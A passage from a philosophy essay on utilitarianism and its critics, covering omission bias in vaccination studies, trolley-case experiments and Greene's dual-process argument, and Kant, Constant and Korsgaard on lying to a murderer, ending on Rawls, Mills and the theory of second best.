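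Hooker's side can reply that this way of explaining convictions could also discredit those that act consequentialists rely on. Smart's complaint about rule worship rests on the conviction that it is absurd to let people suffer for the sake of a rule. If upbringing discredits the convictions Hooker appeals to, the act consequentialist needs to show why it does not discredit Smart's.

### What is still in dispute

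Utilitarians and their critics can agree that people should seldom decide by adding up consequences, and should care about honesty and their friends for their own sake. So anyone who rejected utilitarianism only because they thought it would make people slow, cold or untrustworthy no longer has a reason to reject it.

The disagreement over Juan's trip is smaller than it first seems. Railton says that calling an act "not right" means only that a better one was available, and he treats blame as a separate matter. Most people who are shocked to hear that Juan acted wrongly take this to mean that he should apologise, which Railton has not said. Given the stipulated facts, they can agree with Railton that Juan could have done something better. They may still dispute whether the village's need gives Juan reason to regret going, or whether he was entitled to spend the money on seeing his wife.

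The Frenchman's case leaves more disagreement. If nobody finds out about his warm room, the war goes exactly as it would have otherwise, and he picks up no bad habits, the act utilitarian has nothing to hold against him. The rule consequentialist says he broke a rule that it is best for everyone to accept, and a deontologist may say he took advantage of neighbours who were sitting in the cold. All three would teach people to keep their rooms at 50°F. They disagree about whether he owes his neighbours anything, and no further fact about the gas supply would settle that.

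## Harming and allowing harm in vaccination and trolley cases

Act consequentialists see no moral difference between killing someone and letting that person die, all else being equal. Most people do see a difference, a view philosophers call the doctrine of doing and allowing. *Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines the doctrine roughly as the view that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it.

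A consequentialist can accept the doctrine as a rule of thumb, since people who kill usually mean harm and people who fail to save someone usually don't. Deontologists who hold the doctrine think the moral difference between harming and allowing harm remains even when motives, knowledge and results are the same, so for them it is part of the criterion of rightness. Psychologists have used imaginary cases about vaccines and runaway trolleys to study how ordinary people treat this difference.

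### A vaccine that sometimes kills

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked subjects to imagine that they had a one-year-old child and that a dangerous flu was going round. One child in ten would catch it, and one in a hundred of those would die, so an unvaccinated child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. A vaccine would fully protect against the flu, but its side effects could be fatal. Subjects marked every vaccine death rate, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, at which they would vaccinate. The child would be safer with the vaccine if its death rate was 9 in 10,000 or lower.

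The highest rate that subjects would accept averaged 5.46 for their own child and 5.75 when the question was whether to support a law requiring vaccination. Because nobody could answer below 0, an average of 5.46 means that at least 39% of subjects would turn down some vaccine that made their child safer.

Ritov and Baron describe an earlier experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron that found a much smaller share. A treatment killed 15% of patients, while the untreated disease killed 20%. In 13% of cases, subjects chose no treatment and said they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths. When the treatment killed 20% and the disease 15%, subjects preferred the treatment in only 2% of cases.

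Ritov and Baron call this pattern omission bias and explain it as a good rule that people apply too widely. Someone who fails to prevent a harm may not know about it, whereas someone who causes one usually does. Causing harm also tends to take more effort and to involve worse intentions. And people who know that others are allowed to stand by look after themselves, which is sometimes the most efficient way to prevent harm. None of these reasons applies to a parent who knows both death rates and wants the child to live.

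They also argue that the distinction between harming and allowing harm does not matter morally in itself. Suppose someone must either kill five people or let ten die, and chance alone decides who in a population is in danger. Everyone in the population is twice as likely to die if the person does nothing, so everyone would prefer that the person kill the five. Someone who objects that they would feel terrible about killing is putting their own feelings ahead of other people's lives.

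A further version of the experiment tested whether subjects were reluctant because the vaccine could cause death. This vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so some vaccinated children died of flu. Subjects now accepted an average of 7.13 deaths per 10,000 for their own child, which suggests that they minded deaths more when the vaccine caused them. But this average was still about 1.9 below 9, compared with about 3.5 below for the vaccine that killed. Roughly half of the reluctance therefore appeared even when vaccination could not kill anyone. Some subjects may have distrusted the figures or misread the scale, and others may have wanted a clear benefit before acting at all.

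The label "omission bias" may therefore be too strong. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb question both the "omission" and the "bias". Parents who refuse a real vaccine may simply think it is more dangerous than the disease. If so, they are wrong about the facts, but their moral principles may be the same as everyone else's.

Another of Ritov and Baron's versions gives a clearer example of people applying a rule of thumb where it doesn't hold. They told subjects that all the deaths from side effects would occur among 100 susceptible children in every 10,000, and that no test could identify these children in time. Each child's risk was unchanged as far as any parent could tell, yet the average death rate that subjects accepted fell from 5.46 to 4.35. It is usually sensible to find out more before acting, but in this case no further information was available. Few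 people would defend this reaction once they saw what had produced it. Many philosophers still defend the distinction between doing and allowing harm after decades of argument, so it is harder to dismiss as a mistake.

Later research supports an asymmetry between action and inaction. Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, replicated the bias for judgements of morality and blame, and added questions about causality, intent and regret. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. Their overall estimate was *g* = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), where *g* is the gap between two averages in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of this size means that a randomly chosen rating of a harmful act will be harsher than one of a harmful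 omission about 62% of the time.

The interval is wide, and some tests found signs of publication bias, though the effect remained after most corrections for it. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions, which fits Ritov and Baron's explanation well. People who assign blame have to guess at motives, and harmful acts are usually better evidence of a bad motive than harmful omissions, while people making their own decisions don't need to guess.

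Institutions also treat acts and omissions differently. Ritov and Baron give the example of the Sabin polio vaccine, which occasionally caused polio but was safer overall than the Salk vaccine, which sometimes failed to prevent it. When they wrote, courts had held Sabin's producer liable for the cases the vaccine caused, but nobody had sued Salk's producer. Such liability can discourage companies from making the safer product. Courts may still have practical reasons to treat the two differently, since they can often identify a person whom a vaccine harmed but rarely everyone whom a better vaccine would have saved.

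### What makes a moral judgement an error

In *Moral Heuristics* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this kind of diagnosis to much of everyday morality. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had shown that people judge probabilities by heuristics, which fail in predictable ways. For instance, people judge how common an event is by how easily they remember examples, and so overestimate the risk of plane crashes. Sunstein proposed that moral judgement works the same way. People have simple rules that serve them well in familiar situations, come to treat them as freestanding principles, and then apply them where the reasons for them don't hold.

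In one of Sunstein's examples, many people would choose a car with a weaker airbag over one that is safer overall but whose airbag has a tiny chance of killing the driver. He thinks they are applying a sensible rule against betrayals of trust to equipment that cannot betray anyone. He treats the preference for harmful omissions over harmful acts as another such rule.

It is harder to show that a moral judgement is wrong than an estimate of risk. We can check a guess about plane crashes against the number of crashes. Herman (2019), in *Subjective Moral Biases & Fallacies*, argues that identifying a moral error seems to require an appeal to moral truth, which he thinks scientists cannot legitimately make. He calls Sunstein's treatment of moral heuristics groundbreaking but highly problematic.

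Sunstein saw the difficulty and tried to use a standard that people with different theories could share. This standard, which he called weak consequentialism, judges choices by their consequences but allows violations of rights to count among the bad consequences. But a more permissive standard identifies fewer mistakes. Suppose a parent will accept a vaccine that prevents 10 flu deaths per 10,000 children only if it kills no more than 5.46. The parent is acting as if a death from the vaccine were about 1.8 times as bad as a death from flu. A weak consequentialist who lets killing count as worse than letting die can't call that weighting a mistake without deciding how much worse killing is.

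Herman's solution is to judge people by their own moral views, or by the views they would hold under somewhat better conditions for thinking. By this standard, a committed opponent of racism who discriminates without noticing has made an error, whatever the moral truth may be. So has a parent who, after thinking it over, wants only to give the child the best chance of living but refuses the safer option.

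But another parent might consider the argument, understand every figure, and still say that killing one's child with a vaccine would be worse than losing the child to flu. This parent makes no error by Herman's standard, so showing that they are mistaken would require a moral argument. The standard can be used to show that some people misapply a rule they hold for practical reasons, but not to settle a disagreement between two people who have each thought carefully.

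A deontologist can make such an argument in the vaccine case. The distinction between doing and allowing harm is usually meant to protect people from being harmed for the benefit of others, but here the same child bears the risk and benefits. Surgeons impose small risks of death on patients to spare them larger ones, and deontologists don't usually object. So even someone who thinks the distinction is part of the ideal standard has good reason to think it doesn't apply to a parent's decision to vaccinate.

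The proposed law is a little different because, as Ritov and Baron said, the children who would die from side effects were not necessarily those who would have died of flu. The law would improve every child's chances, but some children may die who would otherwise have lived. People who judge the law by each child's chances in advance will support it, but those who ask whether each actual victim could reasonably complain may hesitate. In their argument about killing five or letting ten die, Ritov and Baron assume that the chances are what matter. This is a substantive moral view, which deontologists can reject without misunderstanding the figures.

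### Pushing a man off a bridge

The trolley cases are harder than the vaccine case because the person who dies gains nothing. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (Shou, Olney and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 55% of participants judged it morally better to turn the trolley, but only 24% judged it better to push the man.

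The doctrine of doing and allowing cannot explain this gap, since both bystanders kill someone. Many deontologists appeal instead to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intending harm is harder to justify than merely foreseeing it. Pushing the man off the bridge works only if the trolley hits him, so the bystander intends that harm. Diverting the trolley would work even if the person on the side track jumped clear, so the bystander there merely foresees the harm.

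Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, thinks the two judgements differ because of how people reach them. *Moral judgments and intuitions*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes research suggesting that emotion drives only non-utilitarian moral judgements. In Greene's version, a dual-process theory, a fast emotional response makes people recoil from pushing the man, while slower, more deliberate thinking leads them to count the lives at stake. The switch case triggers a weaker emotional response, so people usually decide by the number of lives.

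From this theory Greene draws a moral conclusion, which goes roughly as follows.

1. People object to pushing the man because of an automatic emotional response.
2. The response depends on features such as whether the killer uses the force of their own muscles.
3. Those features make no moral difference.
4. So the objection to pushing the man deserves little weight as evidence about right and wrong.
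5. Deontological theories rest heavily on objections of this kind, so they lose much of their support.

This argument adds a psychological mechanism to Hare's point that intuitions suited to common cases go wrong in rare ones. Greene argues that deontologists have built theories to justify an automatic horror of pushing people to their deaths, even in cases where that horror no longer serves its purpose.

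Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the psychology gives almost no support to the moral conclusion. Brain scans may show that an emotional process produces a judgement, but they can't show that the judgement is false, and emotion can respond to things that matter. That conclusion depends on the third premise, that the features in question are irrelevant, and people can only support that premise by thinking about cases, as moral philosophers have always done. He also points out that researchers use agreed answers to identify faulty heuristics in mathematics and statistics, and that ethics has no equivalent.

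Berker adds that the argument examines only deontological judgements. Even if these are based on morally irrelevant factors, consequentialist judgements may leave out relevant ones. Someone who counts five lives against one may have overlooked that the man on the bridge would be used as a tool.

Greene accepts that science cannot establish a moral conclusion by itself, but in later work he replies that it can reveal what people's judgements depend on, which they often can't discover by introspection. Herman mentions racial disparities in sentencing that persist when researchers control for other factors. Judges and jurors may not know that race influenced them, and once they learn that it did, nearly everyone can supply the moral premise that it should not have. Greene also compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings come from evolutionary,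 cultural or personal experience, so he thinks people should rely on them less when they face unfamiliar problems.

His reply is convincing if the reaction depends on physical force, since hardly anyone would say that the permissibility of killing a man by hand depends on how hard one has to push. But according to Shou and colleagues, Greene's group came to describe the trigger as a combination of how directly the harm is caused and whether it is intended. Defenders of double effect think intention is morally important. If people recoil partly because the man is being used to stop the trolley, deontologists can't accept the third premise without giving up the point at issue. The appeal to unfamiliar problems gives everyone a reason to trust their reaction to the footbridge case less, but consequentialists also rely on reactions to strange examples when they argue against rules.

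### How many lives make a difference

Greene's account also has trouble explaining how people respond when more lives can be saved. Experimenters usually offer a choice between one life and five and classify each answer as consequentialist or deontological. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that someone who refuses to kill one person to save five might agree to kill one to save a hundred. This would fit threshold deontology, the view that killing an innocent person is wrong even when it does somewhat more good than harm, but permissible when it does enough good.

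Ryazanov and colleagues distinguish two ways of setting the threshold. One uses the difference between the number of lives saved and the number ended, and the other uses the ratio of lives saved to lives ended. Killing one person to save five gives a difference of 4 and a ratio of 5. Killing ten to save fourteen gives the same difference but a ratio of only 1.4. Across four studies, people's judgements followed the ratio. People also treated a chance of killing several people much like the certainty of killing fewer, as long as the expected ratio was the same. They departed from expected value when it was uncertain whether the victims would be saved.

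This fits poorly with a simple picture in which an emotional alarm competes with a count of the lives at stake. Ryazanov and colleagues think it unlikely that an alarm would go off only when the numbers were fairly small. People seem to have a fairly orderly way of combining the objection to killing with the number of lives at stake.

Both sides can explain the result, so it doesn't prove either criterion. A consequentialist may say that a well-designed heuristic would be a strong rule against killing, with an exception when the stakes are high enough. Brad Hooker's ideal code of rules, which allows people to break other rules to prevent disasters, would produce a similar pattern. A threshold deontologist says that the same pattern reflects what makes killing right or wrong. The three agree about killing one person to save a city, but they may still disagree about killing one to save five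 when the killer knows everything.

### Do people believe the stipulations?

The trolley cases are supposed to remove practical caution by stipulating what will happen. But someone who says "don't push" without accepting the stipulation may only be giving good advice for real situations, where pushing a large man would not reliably stop a trolley. Their answer would then tell us little about criteria of rightness. Ryazanov and colleagues report that participants often substitute their own probabilities for outcomes that experimenters describe as certain. Members of the same group had documented this habit in a 2018 study.

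In *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, Shou and Song (2017) measured these beliefs with two hypothetical cases. In one, a truck driver can swerve into a passer-by to avoid knocking a car with five people in it over a cliff. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent person off a cliff. In their second study, with 401 participants, the instructions stated who would live and who would die, but participants gave the stated deaths an average probability of about 77% and the stated survivals only about 54%. They thought survival was more likely in the truck case, and they were also much more willing to kill in that case.

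People might have adjusted these estimates to excuse a choice they had already made. To check, Shou and Song gave some participants a third option under which nobody would die, such as negotiating with the gangster until the police came. About nine in ten took it, so they had no need to excuse either of the original options. Their estimates for those options were still much the same as everyone else's. The check is incomplete, because someone who finds pushing repellent may doubt that it would work even with no choice to defend.

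After Shou and Song adjusted for participants' beliefs, the remaining difference between the two cases was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that much of the apparent moral distinction was scepticism about the story. However, their first study, with 112 participants, found a significant difference after the same adjustment. In the second, almost everyone who refused to kill gave estimates that still implied killing would have the better expected result.

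Shou and colleagues repeated the exercise with 84 participants and 18 dilemmas, including the two trolley cases. Each dilemma involved killing one person to save five. In only 13.6% of their answers did participants give a 100% probability that the five would survive. From the averages for the trolley cases, we can calculate how many lives participants as a group expected the killing to save.

| | Switch | Footbridge |
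|---|---|---|
| Five survive if the one is killed | 83.6% | 68.5% |
| The one dies if the killing is chosen | 80.3% | 86.4% |
| Five die otherwise | 77.1% | 74.5% |
| The one survives otherwise | 78.2% | 86.8% |
| Expected net lives saved by killing | 2.45 | 1.42 |
| Participants who judged killing morally better | 55% | 24% |

The experimenters had stipulated a net gain of four lives. For the footbridge, participants expected 5 × 0.685 + 0.136 = 3.56 survivors if they pushed, and 5 × 0.255 + 0.868 = 2.14 if they did not, a gain of 1.42. Disbelief therefore reduced the expected benefit of pushing by almost two-thirds, compared with about two-fifths for turning the trolley. Participants still expected pushing to save lives on average, so most of the refusals probably need another explanation, although some individuals may have thought that pushing would do more harm than good.

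An increase of one standard deviation in a participant's estimate of the chance that the five would survive roughly doubled the odds that the participant would favour the killing. With beliefs held constant, those odds were still about three and a half times as high in impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch, as in personal ones, such as the footbridge.

A second experiment by Shou and colleagues tried to make the outcomes more certain. About half of the 272 participants read that people "will" die or survive, and the rest read that the chance was 100%. The 100% wording raised approval of pushing the man from 35.5% to 43.3% and approval of turning the trolley from 78.3% to 82.1%, but the gap between the two cases narrowed only from 43 percentage points to 39.

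That reduction probably understates the effect of caution, since participants who read "100%" may not have believed it either. Together, the experiments suggest that doubts about the outcome explain some of the refusals to push and some of the gap between the cases. They give no good reason to think that doubts explain most of either, because many people still object to pushing even when they expect it to lead to a better outcome.

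### What philosophers answer

Professional philosophers should be better than most people at accepting a stipulation and at distinguishing a criterion from a decision procedure. If the dispute came mainly from failing to do these things, they should largely agree. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed, included both trolley cases. In the *Trolley problem* results, 63.4% accepted or leaned towards turning the trolley and 13.3% towards leaving it alone. In the *Footbridge* results, 22.0% accepted or leaned towards pushing the man and 56.0% towards not pushing him.

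Many individuals must treat the cases differently, because 1,101 philosophers would turn the trolley and 382 would push the man. At least 719 philosophers therefore favoured turning it but not pushing him. Only 4.4% of respondents said that the footbridge question was too unclear to answer, and 4.9% said that there was no fact of the matter.

They were just as divided about theories of normative ethics. Respondents could choose more than one theory, and 37.0% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32.1% towards deontology and 30.6% towards consequentialism. The shares who chose a single theory were 25.0% for virtue ethics, 19.7% for deontology and 21.4% for consequentialism.

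The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* describes a study by Fiery Cushman and Eric Schwitzgebel of 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy. Consequentialists were more likely than deontologists and virtue ethicists to endorse sacrificing one person to save more people. We would expect this if the respondents were stating what they thought made acts right. But the finding doesn't show whether their theories or their verdicts came first, since people may become consequentialists because they are willing to push the man, or deontologists because they aren't.

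The match between consequentialism and favouring pushing is far from perfect. The survey found 532 philosophers who accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, so even if everyone who favoured pushing was among them, at least 150 did not favour it. Some of these 150 may have been attracted to another theory as well. Others may have been giving practical advice, since the survey asked what one "ought" to do without asking in which sense they took the word. The wording may therefore have blurred practical advice and ideal moral standards, even if few of these philosophers confused the two.

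The figures also can't show that philosophers' verdicts are free of the influences that affect everyone else. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found moral philosophers as susceptible as other people to the order in which they read familiar cases such as the trolley problem, though that order has no bearing on whether pushing a man is right. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited to take the survey completed it, and many of those who did specialize in subjects other than ethics.

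Still, if learning the distinction between rules of thumb and ideal standards could clear up the confusion, it should be rarer among people who teach that distinction, and the survey shows no sign that philosophers' views are converging. At comparable departments, the share who would leave the trolley on its course rose from 7.6% in 2009 to 11.9% in 2020. The best explanation of philosophers' division over the footbridge case is that many of them really disagree about what makes killing wrong.

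### What is left once the facts are agreed

Most of the disagreement disappears in the vaccine case. Parents who trust the figures and want to give their child the best chance of survival should accept a vaccine that kills 9 in 10,000 to prevent a disease that kills 10. Deontologists can agree, because nobody is sacrificing the child for anyone else. A parent who still refuses may believe that causing their own child's death is worse than failing to prevent it, even when they take the risk for the child's sake. That would be a real moral disagreement, although the experiments don't show how many parents would keep this view after hearing the argument. Supporters and opponents of a compulsory vaccine may also disagree about whether a child who dies from it has a complaint that a child who dies of flu does not.

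Distinguishing rules of thumb from ideal standards resolves much less of the footbridge dispute. Consequentialists and deontologists can agree that nobody should teach children to push people off bridges, that a bystander could never be sure the push would work, and that a person who felt no reluctance would be dangerous. But they still disagree about a case in which the push is certain to save the five, nobody else will ever learn of it, and the bystander will never be tempted to push anyone again. An act consequentialist says that the bystander should push. On this view, the bystander may feel dreadful afterwards, as Hare felt guilty about lying to the border guards, but has not wronged the man and owes his family no apology. Many deontologists say that the man had a claim not to be killed for other people's benefit, and that letting the five die would not have wronged anyone in the same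 way. A threshold deontologist may agree with them and still push if the trolley is heading for five hundred people.

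## Lying to a murderer, and rules made for an ideal world

Hare's archangel needs no rules of thumb, because he knows everything and reasons perfectly, but even he would have to deal with murderers and liars. Some moral principles seem to suit a world in which everyone follows them. A person who states one may only appear to disagree with someone giving guidance for the world as it is. Better reasoning would not close the gap between such principles and that guidance, because the gap comes from other people's behaviour. The best-known dispute it might explain is whether to lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding.

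### Constant and Kant in 1797

Benjamin Constant, a political writer and defender of the French republic, raised the example in *Des réactions politiques* (1797). Some people blamed abstract principles for the disasters of the Revolution. Constant replied that when a true principle seems impossible to apply, people have overlooked an intermediate principle that connects it to their circumstances. For example, he held that people should obey only laws they helped to make. A small community can apply this directly, but a large country would fall into disorder if it tried, so it needs the intermediate principle that people may take part through representatives.

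Constant treated truthfulness in the same way. He thought society would be impossible if people took the duty to tell the truth absolutely and in isolation, and he mentioned a German philosopher who had gone so far as to call it a crime to lie to murderers looking for a friend hidden in one's house. But he thought society would also collapse if people rejected the duty, so he looked for the missing principle.

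1. A duty in one person corresponds to a right in another.
2. People therefore have a duty to tell the truth only to those who have a right to it.
3. Nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.
4. So the householder does not owe the murderer the truth.

Constant held that intermediate principles are as fixed as first principles, so he did not regard "tell the truth" as a rule of thumb. He feared that letting circumstances override principles would leave people subject to arbitrary power. On his account, "tell the truth" leaves out a condition that was always part of the duty.

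The German philosopher was Immanuel Kant. According to Jens Timmermann's *Introduction* to *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie* (2025), Kant had never defended this view in print but now accepted it as his own. The example was also much older than either of them. Augustine told of a bishop, Firmus, who was hiding a man from the emperor's messengers and said, even under torture, that he would neither lie nor betray him. Kant ruled out this response by stipulating that the householder must answer yes or no.

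Kant's *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797) rejects Constant's solution. Kant thought that a "right to the truth" made no sense, because truth is not a possession that we can grant to one person and refuse to another. He agreed that the householder does no wrong to a murderer who forces him to speak. But he held that the lie wrongs mankind in general, because it makes people's statements less credible, as far as one lie can, and so weakens every right that rests on a contract. He allowed intermediate principles to specify how a principle applies, but not to add exceptions, which would destroy its universality. Constant had said that people must never abandon a true principle, and Kant accused him of abandoning the principle of truthfulness.

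Kant added a story to assign responsibility for what happens after the householder answers. Suppose the householder says that his friend is not at home, and the friend has slipped out unseen. The murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him. If the householder had told the truth, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house. Kant thought that a householder who tells the truth is not to blame for what follows, while one who lies must answer for every consequence, however unforeseeable. Read as practical advice, the story is a poor argument for honesty as a rule of thumb, since luck could just as easily favour the lie.

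The philosopher Allen Wood has come close to saying that Kant was only giving advice. He thinks Kant exaggerated in his absolute statements about lying, partly for the effect on his audience. Timmermann replies that Kant would then have been lying in those statements, since he also counted it as a lie to claim certainty one doesn't have.

### What the universal law test permits

Kant stated his basic moral principle, the categorical imperative, in several ways that he believed were equivalent. In *The Right to Lie* (1986), Christine Korsgaard argues that they give different answers about whether we may lie to the murderer.

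Under the Formula of Universal Law, people should act only on maxims that they could also will as universal laws. A maxim consists of a proposed act and its purpose. As Korsgaard interprets the test, we imagine that everyone in the same circumstances acts on the maxim, and ask whether the act would still achieve its purpose. The maxim of making a false promise to get money fails, because if everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises. Most lies fail for the same reason, since they deceive only because people usually tell the truth.

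The lie to the murderer is different if he hides his purpose, as Korsgaard assumes he would. Even if everyone always lied to murderers, he would expect a true answer, because he would think the householder did not know what he was planning. The lie would therefore still work if everyone told it, even if they announced in advance that they would.

The case is different if the murderer declares his intentions, because he would then expect a lie. Korsgaard says that the householder should then refuse to answer, and may lie only if the murderer forces an answer out of him. This complicates the reading, because the pursuer in older versions of the story usually comes openly. In *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (2025), Timmermann quotes a children's story from 1792 in which a captain storms in with his sword drawn, looking for his servant. Timmermann doubts that we want permission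 to lie to depend on whether the murderer is being deceitful. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* goes further against Korsgaard and argues that the Formula of Universal Law forbids the lie too.

Korsgaard's version of the test also permits a lie that few people would defend. Suppose a philanthropist pretends to conduct a survey so that he can find people who meet his conditions for a gift. Someone who sees through this could lie and get the money. The lie would work even if everyone told it, because the philanthropist thinks nobody knows what he is doing. Korsgaard accepts that she cannot show this lie to be impermissible. She says only that there is no good reason to tell it, and that the best response is to tell the philanthropist his trick has failed.

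### What the humanity formula forbids

The Formula of Humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Korsgaard bases her test on Kant's remark that the victim of a false promise cannot possibly assent to it. It doesn't matter whether the victim would mind. A thief who steals something its owner was about to give him still uses the owner merely as a means.

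Suppose a man asks to borrow money and falsely promises to repay it next week. The lender knows he is lying, but she wants him to have the money and hands it over. Korsgaard says the lender has given him a present, and perhaps pretended to accept his promise, but hasn't actually accepted it. A false promise deceives only someone who doesn't know it is false, so nobody can accept one knowing what it is. The same is true of every lie, including the lie to the murderer. Korsgaard considers coercion and deception the most basic ways of wronging people, because coercion removes their power to refuse and deception removes the knowledge they need to choose.

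Korsgaard thinks this standard applies even to someone who tidies up an anecdote to get the reaction they want. It would also forbid the compliment to the soloist who sang flat, since she could not knowingly accept false praise. Ruth could therefore object on Kantian grounds that the friend was managing the soloist's beliefs instead of giving her the truth and letting her decide what to think.

### A theory with two levels

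Korsgaard uses the difference between the formulas to build a two-level theory. The Formula of Humanity describes an ideal of human relations, in which everyone who contributes to a result has a chance to choose it. People should live up to this ideal in ordinary life. When doing so would make them tools of evil, they may instead treat it as a goal, resisting with lies or force while working towards a world in which nobody has to. The Formula of Universal Law applies however bad the circumstances, and sets the limit on what people may do.

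She thinks a good person would lie to the murderer, partly from a duty to help others and partly from self-respect, because the murderer wants to use the householder's honesty for an evil end and the householder should not let him. But she agrees with Kant that a householder who tells the truth is not an accomplice, since the murderer alone commits the murder.

Many people would say more simply that the householder may lie because the consequences of honesty would be so bad. A threshold deontologist treats killing in much the same way. Korsgaard objects that this view of lying leaves people to guess how bad the consequences must be, and that if very bad consequences can justify a lie, it is hard to explain why slightly bad ones cannot. Her own condition depends on evil rather than the size of the harm, but applying it also takes judgement. She calls even the philanthropist's trick a trivial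 case of dealing with evil.

Hare's two levels of thinking are based on the difference between perfect and limited reasoners, while Korsgaard's are based on whether other people behave well, so her householder could know everything about the murderer and still need both levels. A Kantian can therefore say that a dispute confuses an ideal with practical guidance without accepting that good consequences make acts right.

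The two theories also treat regret differently. Hare valued his guilt about lying to the border guards as part of a good upbringing. Korsgaard thinks regret is appropriate because even a justified lie falls short of a standard good people identify with.

### Whether Kant could accept this

Korsgaard presents her theory as a modification of Kant's views, and it would be hard to defend as an account of what he meant. His essay is about a murderer, so he had bad people in mind, and he still called truthfulness "a sacred unconditional command of reason". According to Timmermann, the duty not to lie was for decades Kant's prime example of a strict obligation. In his late ethics, Kant held that any untruthful statement degrades the person who makes it, and that people owe truthfulness to themselves. If so, the murderer's behaviour cannot release the householder from the duty, because the householder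 never owed it to the murderer.

Kant was less strict in his earlier lectures on ethics. Korsgaard quotes notes from them in which he says that if silence cannot save him, his lie is "a weapon of defense". But Timmermann warns against using these lectures to interpret the later essay. In the 1770s, Kant thought that lying was wrong because it broke an unspoken contract that lets people exchange information, and such a contract can allow exceptions in emergencies. By the 1790s he had given up this explanation in ethics, and the exceptions with it.

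Korsgaard's comparison with war is more persuasive. Kant regarded peace as a condition of the highest political good, but he did not ask nations to be pacifists and let their enemies conquer them. He proposed laws of war that would keep peace possible later. Korsgaard asks why individuals aren't allowed to treat honesty the way nations treat peace. The comparison leaves Kant with a difference to explain, though it doesn't show that he agreed with her.

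Kant had an answer to the wider complaint that his ethics leaves good people powerless. As Korsgaard explains it, he thought morality gives us reason to believe in a God who has arranged nature so that acting well helps to bring about the ideal, in ways we cannot see. People without this faith need another reason to act as if the ideal world already existed. The only one the 1797 essay gives is that lying damages contracts. Even Timmermann, who has spent nearly 25 years on the essay, calls this argument "woefully inadequate". A lie to a murderer gives honest people very little reason to distrust one another's contracts.

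### Rawls's ideal theory and Mills's criticism

Korsgaard took the structure of her theory from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls's ideal theory describes what a perfectly just society would be like. He assumes that everyone acts justly, which he calls strict compliance, and that history, nature and the economy make justice achievable. These idealisations are deliberate simplifications that make the question manageable. Non-ideal theory covers what to do when the assumptions fail, including punishment, war, resistance to unjust governments and compensation for past wrongs.

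The ideal also sets priorities for non-ideal theory. Rawls thought a just society would give everyone equal liberties and not trade them for economic gains. But Korsgaard explains that he allowed temporary inequality where people are so poor that equal liberties are an empty formality, provided that the inequality helps make those liberties real. She adds that affirmative action may be right where formal equality of opportunity achieves little for black people and women.

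Some arguments about affirmative action may therefore rest on a confusion. A critic who says employers should never consider race may be describing a just society, and a supporter of affirmative action can agree with that description. They would then disagree only about how to get there. But the critic may mean that considering race wrongs the rejected applicant now, whatever it achieves later. In that case, they would still disagree after distinguishing ideal from non-ideal theory.

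In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005), the philosopher Charles Mills argued that ideal theory tends to obscure injustice, which suits the people who benefit from that injustice. Jason Stanley, in *The legacy of Charles Mills*, interprets this as an objection to treating structural injustices as incidental. Rawls's ideal theory, for example, assumes that there are no massive historical injustices to correct, such as the oppression of black people and women. Philosophers who always start from this assumption may never learn how oppression works, and so may give bad advice about ending it.

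We can apply the criticism to another of Kant's examples, in which a servant follows orders and tells a visitor that his master is not at home. The master slips away and commits a crime that a watchman sent to arrest him would otherwise have prevented. Kant says that the servant is partly to blame, since he violated a duty to himself by lying. A critic who follows Mills would ask what happens to servants who disobey, and whether an ethics of frankness between equals suits a household in which one person can dismiss the other.

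Mills's criticism is most damaging to philosophers who describe a just society and stop there. Rawls and Korsgaard can reply that they need an ideal to say what is wrong with the present and what to aim for. But people can often tell that one arrangement is better than another without knowing what a perfect one would be like, just as they can tell which of two singers is more in tune without having heard a perfect performance. An ideal would be more useful if people could also work out from it which way to move, but economists have found a general reason to doubt that they can.

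### Why coming closer to an ideal can make things worse

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published "The General Theory of Second Best". They showed that when people can't meet every condition for the best possible result, meeting as many as they can may not be the best course. Julien Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, gives the example of a cook who starts making a chocolate cake and finds that there is no chocolate. The cook would do better to buy a cake or make something else than to follow the rest of the recipe.

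Lancaster's own illustration was an economy with three sectors: one competitive, one a monopoly that nobody can change, and one a monopoly that the government regulates. In the ideal economy, the price of each good would equal the cost of producing one more unit of it. Lancaster found that the best price in the regulated sector is generally higher than this, because the other monopoly still charges too much. Buyers compare prices, so setting the ideal price for one good while another is overpriced can distort their choices.

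Disarmament is a simpler example. Suppose two hostile countries each get 10 if both disarm, a country that disarms alone gets 0, and a country that stays armed gets 4 whatever its rival does. The table shows what one country gets.

| | Rival disarms | Rival stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm | 10 | 0 |
| Stay armed | 4 | 4 |

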